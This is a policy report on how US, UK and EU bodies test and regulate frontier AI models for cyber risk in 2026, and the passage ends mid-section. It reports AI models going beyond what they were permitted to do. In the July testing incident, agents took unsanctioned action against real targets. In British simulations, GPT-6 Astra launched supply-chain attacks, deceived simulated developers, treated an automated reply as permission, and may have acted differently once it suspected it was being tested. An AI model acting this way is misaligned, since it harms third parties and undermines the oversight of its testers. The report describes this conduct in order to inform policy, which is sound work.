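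Some members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with mandatory reviews. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* compares the bill with the order. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information on training, safety tests and release plans, before first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could proceed with the release. The bill went to two House committees.

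### How UK AISI tests models

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no regulatory powers either. It has worked with the American testers from early on. Its list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that the two institutes ran jointly before deployment in late 2024. They also jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. UK AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day as CAISI.

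The AI Security Institute uses its results to help government prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British businesses. The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

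The AI Security Institute deliberately makes conditions permissive for cyber tests. Its *Incident Report* describes how testers disabled some safety filters and gave models access to the open internet. This brings out more of a model's ability, but it is risky. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. It emerged that agents (models acting on their own over many steps) had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install in order to reach their systems) in that incident.

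### The Mythos Preview test

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in two ways, one of which was capture-the-flag exercises. These require a model to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

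Each of those exercises tests a single skill. A real intrusion takes many steps across many machines, and one failure can end it. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network on which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. A model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that it reads and writes, in each attempt.

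Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further. But real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders watching it and did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm. The institute concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access, but that it was not yet clear how it would do against well-defended ones.

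Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office computers before reaching the machinery, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. In May the institute tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, and a government that had tested only the April version would not have known that the newer one could.

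OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon achieved results similar to Mythos Preview's. It completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and scored 71.4% on expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview on the same suite, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Logan Graham of Anthropic had expected rivals to take six to 18 months to release similarly powerful models. Judged by these tests, OpenAI took only weeks, which left governments much less time to use any early warning.

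### The GPT-6 Astra test

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September. This time the testers looked at whether the model would attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack. They gave it an ordinary cyber evaluation and recorded whether it went outside the permitted scope. They turned off the cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such behaviour, to see what the model would attempt without them. The testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models play the part of the computers and people the tested model deals with, so every action was simulated (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

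Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Its methods included deceiving simulated software developers. Even after the testers rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

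Astra often requested permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The institute therefore concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, so the 29.2% figure is a poor guide to how often the public version would succeed.

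UK AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to go out of bounds, but OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. OpenAI gave models extremely hard tasks and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Sol did so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, called Astra the company's "most aligned model to date".

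Both results can be correct, because the scenarios differed and a model may respect one kind of boundary but not another. But an official who had only the company's account would reasonably have thought Astra was the safer of the two models in this respect. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and the public had only that account until the British results came out more than three weeks later.

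### The December test

On 1 December UK AISI published a harder test of the model's ability, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company network whose design had passed a security review and has no deliberately planted way in. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. The institute had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

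GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, and Sol in none. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the typical successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run took five hours and 18 minutes.

A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended, although the models still had no login details. The test therefore shows what they can do after someone has broken into a network, but not whether they could break in themselves. The institute ran the test without internet access. The NCSC called the models' performance "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

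### The American and British arrangements compared

| | US: CAISI agreements | US: Executive Order 14409, section 3 | UK: AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements with each company | Executive order creating a voluntary framework | Voluntary agreements with each company |
| Tester | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | Benchmark by the Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director decides which models are covered | UK AISI |
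| Model version | Frequently one with reduced or no safeguards | Not specified in the order | Often one with some safeguards disabled |
| Time allowed | No minimum announced | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | No minimum announced |
| Staff and budget | About $15 million in 2026 | No separate budget in the order | Almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff |
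| Publication | Model reports stopped in June 2026 | Classified benchmark; framework unpublished in September 2026 | Publishes selected results, sometimes after release |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None |

Transformer's figures would put UK AISI's budget a little under $90 million. The difference in budget may explain why OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. But some of CAISI's work is classified, and companies could not publish those findings in a system card, so the comparison may make CAISI look less effective than it is.

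### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations but not to UK AISI. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official said the reason was that American systems should be secure before the models went to partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

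Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had announced that it was working with the US government to offer Mythos 5.1 to more partners in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit a model to the British testers.

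UK AISI tested Astra before its release, only weeks before the request was reported. This shows that as late as that summer, an American developer could give the British institute a model at the Critical cyber level before the public had it. It does not prove the official wrong, because the US government may have tested Astra first and raised no objection.

The US-first request resembles the sequence in Executive Order 14409, in which the US government sees a model before other trusted partners do. The order doesn't define "trusted partner", so an allied government's testers might count as one. But section 3 makes participation voluntary for developers and gives the National Cyber Director only a consultative role, with no authority to decide which foreign governments may test a model.

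Limiting the number of early testers has some merit. Each one is another place from which a model could escape or be stolen, and UK AISI's incident in July showed that testers can lose control. However, UK AISI tests models to find dangers, and it has more staff for this than CAISI. Withholding a model from it could leave American officials knowing less about the model too. Britain also has its own networks to protect.

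The policy lasted only a few weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whose lobbying the Telegraph credited for the change, said the government had been working with Washington to keep its access to the most powerful models before release. In a speech that day he also said two government pilots had used frontier models to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

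According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models" but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example did not show that either had resumed sharing. The December results are better evidence for OpenAI, since UK AISI could hardly have tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled unless the company had helped, but they don't show whether the test took place before release. The evidence for Anthropic is less clear, as the institute's list of publications up to late October has no test of Mythos 5.1.

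When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has no law giving it a claim to the models, and the US administration had changed its position twice within a few months.

### Access for the EU and other allies

In a letter published in September, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, which would rule out the EU AI Office and the governments of EU member states. It is unclear from the letter whether any of them had used the earlier Mythos Preview, which UK AISI tested in April and May. Bloomberg reported that earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

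Other governments can learn from Britain's tests. In May 2026, UK AISI and Australia's AI Safety Institute agreed to share research findings and work together on testing methods. In June, UK AISI issued a joint statement with Germany on managing the risks of advanced AI. Shared findings can help an ally prepare its defences, but the ally can't use them to search its own hospitals' software for flaws, as it could with the model. The October reversal, as reported, applies only to Britain. An EU government that wanted Mythos 5.1 would still have had to rely on Anthropic's stated plan to add international partners, which depended on coordination with the US government.

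## Whether voluntary review is voluntary in practice

None of the American testing arrangements legally compels a developer to take part, so review is voluntary in law. For it to be voluntary in practice, a developer must also be able to refuse without serious consequences. An employee whose contract lets her turn down weekend work, for example, isn't really free to do so if everyone who turns it down loses their job.

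Some critics think US review fails the practical test. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who sees existing legal powers turning into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the regime "informal" and says it has no consistent rules. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

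1. The government holds other powers over AI developers. It can restrict their exports, stop buying their products or designate them a security risk.
2. It has used or threatened to use those powers because of a model's cyber capabilities.
3. A developer that declines review must expect the same treatment.
4. Review is therefore compulsory in effect.

The third premise doesn't follow from the first two. A government could restrict models it considers dangerous and still leave alone a company that refuses a test. The clearest proof of the third premise would be a case where a developer refused and then suffered for it, but none of the three main cases, all from June 2026, involved an outright refusal.

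### How the executive order was negotiated

In early May the Trump administration was considering an executive order that would make review mandatory, according to reports cited in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). Mythos Preview had prompted the idea. Some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them.

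That comparison was left out of the text. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) writes that the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing. But it would have let developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony. It cancelled the event after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop frontier models, and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want a "blocker" in the way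 of the US lead over China.

The order he signed on 2 June cut the period from 90 days to 30. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lobbying led to the cut.

Other developers worked with officials on the plan. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company spent ten weeks working closely with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies as the government developed the order's approach. OpenAI said in June that it was helping to develop the framework the order called for. Developers had some bargaining power, since a few phone calls were apparently enough to stop a signing. But helping to write the terms of a request does not mean a company is free to refuse it.

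Critics disagreed about whether the finished order was voluntary in practice. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the voluntarism was a "fiction" that would give officials more ways to control developers. Within ten days, the Commerce Department had provided some evidence for Thierer's view.

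### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, who received it for defensive work.

The US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic had warned at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

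At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

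The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic learned that the concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with White House officials the same Friday, according to a PBS report by Sy and Hudgins.

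Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5. These results deserve some suspicion because Anthropic was testing a complaint about its own product. But Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report also thought the government had overreacted, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

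The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct. It said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic "failed to respond seriously", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when officials had first contacted the company and whether they had asked it to pause or fix the model voluntarily. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), requested a reply by 26 June. The answers would help show whether Anthropic had ignored a request or never had the chance to respond to one.

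On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and to its own foreign employees, without a licence. He wrote that the company's engagement had "yielded significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

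Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which had prompted the shutdown.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June included conditions. According to Spencer Fane's summary, Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

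On the same day, Anthropic published a longer list of promises. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised to give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help them. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication. These commitments go well beyond what its scaling policy promises governments about cyberattacks.

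The directive is strong evidence that the government will use export controls over cyber risk, but much weaker evidence that it punishes developers who refuse review, because Anthropic had accepted review and still lost its models. The settlement better supports the critics. Before 12 June, Anthropic could have stopped giving officials early access without breaking any condition set by Commerce. Afterwards, stopping might have counted as a failure to work with the government on future releases, and the licence requirement could have returned. Neither side has published the detailed terms, so it isn't certain that refusing a test would breach them.

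### Whether Commerce had the power

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as an unprecedented use of export control law. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce can use to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds several weaknesses in the legal basis. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision makes clear that using a model is an export.

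Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and reads a reply, but never receives the model's weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology was not a release.

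Commerce's best answer would probably be distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. But the regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat with a model a release.

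The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the question.

A power can give the government leverage even if its legality is doubtful. Spencer Fane points out that directives of this kind carry criminal penalties, so a company that thinks an order is unlawful will usually obey it first and challenge it later. An 18-day shutdown of a company's best model does real damage before a judge has considered the case. The critics' argument requires only that the government can use the power quickly and that a developer can't safely ignore it.

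The government's other powers add less to the argument. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Trump planned to phase out government use of its products, but the dispute was about autonomous weapons. The dispute shows that officials will use procurement and security designations against an AI developer, but not that they will do so over cyber risk.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

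Unlike Anthropic, which had received an order, OpenAI received a request. Before launch, it had shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the company began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic lost its models. Quartz (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, then asked OpenAI to stagger the release.

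On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to around 20 companies. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the preview at the government's request. It did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", but accepted this one as the best route to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI assessed Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, as below the Critical cyber level in its Preparedness Framework.

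Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI's post mentions only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI also said that it shared names and officials gave feedback. This differs little from approval, because a company that submits a name and waits for an objection is in effect asking for approval. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* goes further, citing one source who claimed that Washington had cautioned OpenAI not to release the model without approval. If true, that would be close to a threat.

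CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said on 7 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to go ahead. The company released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. This appears to be legally correct, since OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary and no licence requirement for GPT-5.6 is publicly known. The official also cited the June order's clause against mandatory licensing, but Commerce had used a different law on Anthropic despite that clause.

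OpenAI would have had good reason to take the request seriously, because it had just seen a rival lose its two best models in an evening. It was also trying to shape the permanent process, and less than two weeks of restricted sales was a fairly small concession. The case shows that a developer will accept a government-vetted customer list that no law requires. Quartz noted that this went beyond the review in the June order, which did not yet have a finished framework. The case doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

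### The pressure on Meta

Meta came closest to declining. After CAISI's announcement of 5 May, it was the only major US developer without a testing agreement. By 24 June, twelve days after the directive to Anthropic, the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models, and Meta's policy staff were in tense talks with the Commerce Department, according to *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026).

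Meta's public reply was conciliatory, and Hale (2026) took the headline *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* from it. Neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced a signature since. Meta signed the White House accord in September, but that accord doesn't give CAISI access to unreleased models.

Meta's case suggests that refusing review does not reliably bring punishment. Meta had held out for at least seven weeks, and Zuckerberg had lobbied against the executive order, yet there is no public sign that Commerce restricted Meta's models or threatened to. Officials may have been patient because Meta said it wanted to sign, or because its models worried them less than Anthropic's did. Meta still faced pressure to explain in public why it had not joined its rivals, but that is much less serious than losing every customer overnight.

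### The case for calling review voluntary

Critics of the arrangement object to powers outside the order, though defenders can point to the order's clause against licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that a voluntary framework can become something companies feel obliged to follow, because those that stay out may face informal pressure and damage to their reputation. Meta's experience fits that prediction better than the idea of a hidden licensing system.

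Developers' help in designing the framework doesn't show whether review is voluntary. Those who consider it voluntary can argue that companies don't usually help to set up a system that coerces them, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's involvement suggests that they saw some benefit in the framework. But a developer that expects officials to intervene anyway also has good reason to help write the rules, so we would expect it to participate even if review were compulsory in practice.

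Anthropic's experience weakens a more practical defence, that early review may spare a company worse treatment later. Officials who find a problem before launch can ask for a delay, but if they learn of it afterwards they may want a recall. OpenAI's staged launch delayed wide sales by 13 days, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using. Yet Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, which didn't protect it when Amazon's report arrived three days after the release.

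The defence also partly supports the critics. If review protects a company from restrictions, a company that refuses review goes without that protection. Whether this amounts to coercion depends on why officials would restrict the model. If they would restrict any model with a certain weakness, tested or not, a company that refused review would lose only the chance to fix the weakness earlier. If they restricted a model because its developer had refused review, they would be penalising the refusal.

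The government has published no criteria for telling these apart. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 could reproduce Amazon's results, yet Commerce left that model on the market, which suggests that officials weren't applying one standard to everyone. One innocent explanation is that Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so even a small gap in those safeguards might have seemed more alarming than the same behaviour from a weaker model. The House members asked Commerce about this, including whether it had tested every model against the same standard.

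### What a refusal would probably cost

The evidence supports the first premise, though a court might not uphold the export controls. It also supports the second, based on one clear use against Anthropic and a reported warning to OpenAI. The third premise, as the critics state it, is unproven. No developer is known to have lost a model for declining a test, and the one that held out longest faced pressure but no other known penalty.

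A weaker version of the third premise is easier to defend. A developer doesn't need to be certain of punishment to feel that it can't refuse. Even a one-in-ten chance of an order like the one of 12 June would be reason enough to accept a few weeks of testing. The fear is greatest for companies whose models are best at cyberattacks, since those models are the most likely to alarm officials. For them, review in the summer of 2026 was probably not voluntary in practice. A company with weaker models could refuse at less risk, though it might still come under the sort of pressure Meta faced.

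The risk may also have grown since the spring. In June, Gizmodo, citing The Information, reported that officials had been considering a general system of federal control over AI models, based on export laws. When the White House asked for new models to go to American testers before British ones, Anthropic appeared to comply with that too.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under a statute of that kind, a developer would at least know the penalty for a refusal in advance and could challenge it in court.

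## What the law requires developers to report

The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have statutes that set penalties for failing to report. Developers have to report on a model's cyberattack capability because it is one of several severe risks these laws cover. None of the laws requires developers to let officials test a model before release. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's law since January 2026. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

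### The EU's two documents

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to have a significant effect on the EU market. The Act doesn't set a number of deaths or amount of damage that defines this risk. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in the US order that President Trump revoked. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computing threshold. The notice can arrive before training ends, but it doesn't show how well the model can hack.

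According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). A company that signs must assess certain named risks for every model the chapter covers. An example framework by METR (2025) lists "cyber offence" as one of four key systemic risks, and describes it as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". "Enabling" covers a model that helps a human hacker as well as one that attacks by itself.

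Signatories send the EU AI Office two documents. The first is a safety framework, which sets out the company's risk tiers and the protections it would need at each one. The framework must also estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. For cyber offence, this estimate could give officials months of warning, but the company may express it as a range of dates or a probability, and it defines the tiers itself. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it.

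The second document, the Model Report, covers one particular model. It includes all the test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks and explains how the company ran and scored the tests. The company must add at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. The samples let officials judge a result for themselves. For example, a low score on a hacking test would be less reassuring if the samples showed the model refusing the task rather than failing at it. The report also describes in general terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

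A signatory must send the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send a shorter interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The EU therefore gets far more detail than any US agency can demand, but most of it arrives on release day, too late to warn possible targets such as hospitals before the release.

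The Act's confidentiality rules bind the AI Office, and signatories publish only summaries, and only "as necessary". A company may also redact its Model Report where national security laws that apply to the company require it. If the NSA classified the results of its own tests on an American model, the developer might have to leave them out of the EU's copy, even though they could be the most important results for European networks.

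### Signing the code and declining it

By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that concerns cyberattacks. Meta had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, complaining that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.ai were not on the list either. For Mistral, which had promised governments little beyond the Seoul text, the code adds firm deadlines for any model that counts as a systemic risk.

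Signatories can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. CSET calls this a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code is obeying the law. But the code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies outside the code give up this benefit.

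The Act still requires Meta to notify the Commission of a large model, test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but Meta has to show by other adequate means that it has done so. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company in this position compare its own measures with the code's and explain the differences. It also warns that the company may face more requests for information.

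The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, including test results, and to supply it when the AI Office asks, whereas signatories have promised to send their results without being asked. If Meta, which has not signed, released a model with strong cyber capabilities, it could lawfully withhold its results until the Commission requested them. The Commission would therefore have to know enough to make the request.

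### What the Commission can do

The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They include requesting information, gaining access to models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission requested information late that month.

A request for information is the mildest of the three powers and does not imply that the company has broken the law, but the company can no longer choose what to disclose. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the documentation that the company must already keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine the company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, through the developer's servers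 or by other technical means. CAISI and UK AISI do not have this power.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million. No US state can impose a fine close to that size for one violation.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Few of these older models are likely to matter much for cyberattacks by then, because the most capable models of 2026 are all newer and already have to follow the rules.

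### One definition of cyber risk in three states

California's SB 53 supplied most of the wording for the New York and Illinois laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes operations used later to refine the model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers have to publish anything about a model's risks. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it could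 release a model that can break into networks without reporting that ability to anyone. The penalties for missing reports also apply only to large developers.

As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, shows, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

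- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out a large part of dual-use cyber capability. The laws count expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, but not with hacking. If a criminal used a model to shut down a power grid and approved each step himself, the attack might kill hundreds of people and still fall outside the second category, because a human supervised it. The laws are much better suited to models that attack on their own, as GPT-6 Astra did in the British simulations when it went after targets nobody had given it. The laws don't define "cyberattack", so developers have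 some room to decide what counts.

The EU has no such limit, so a company could reasonably conclude that a model that makes human hackers much more effective poses a systemic risk under EU law but not, on that ground alone, a catastrophic risk under California law.

### What a developer owes California

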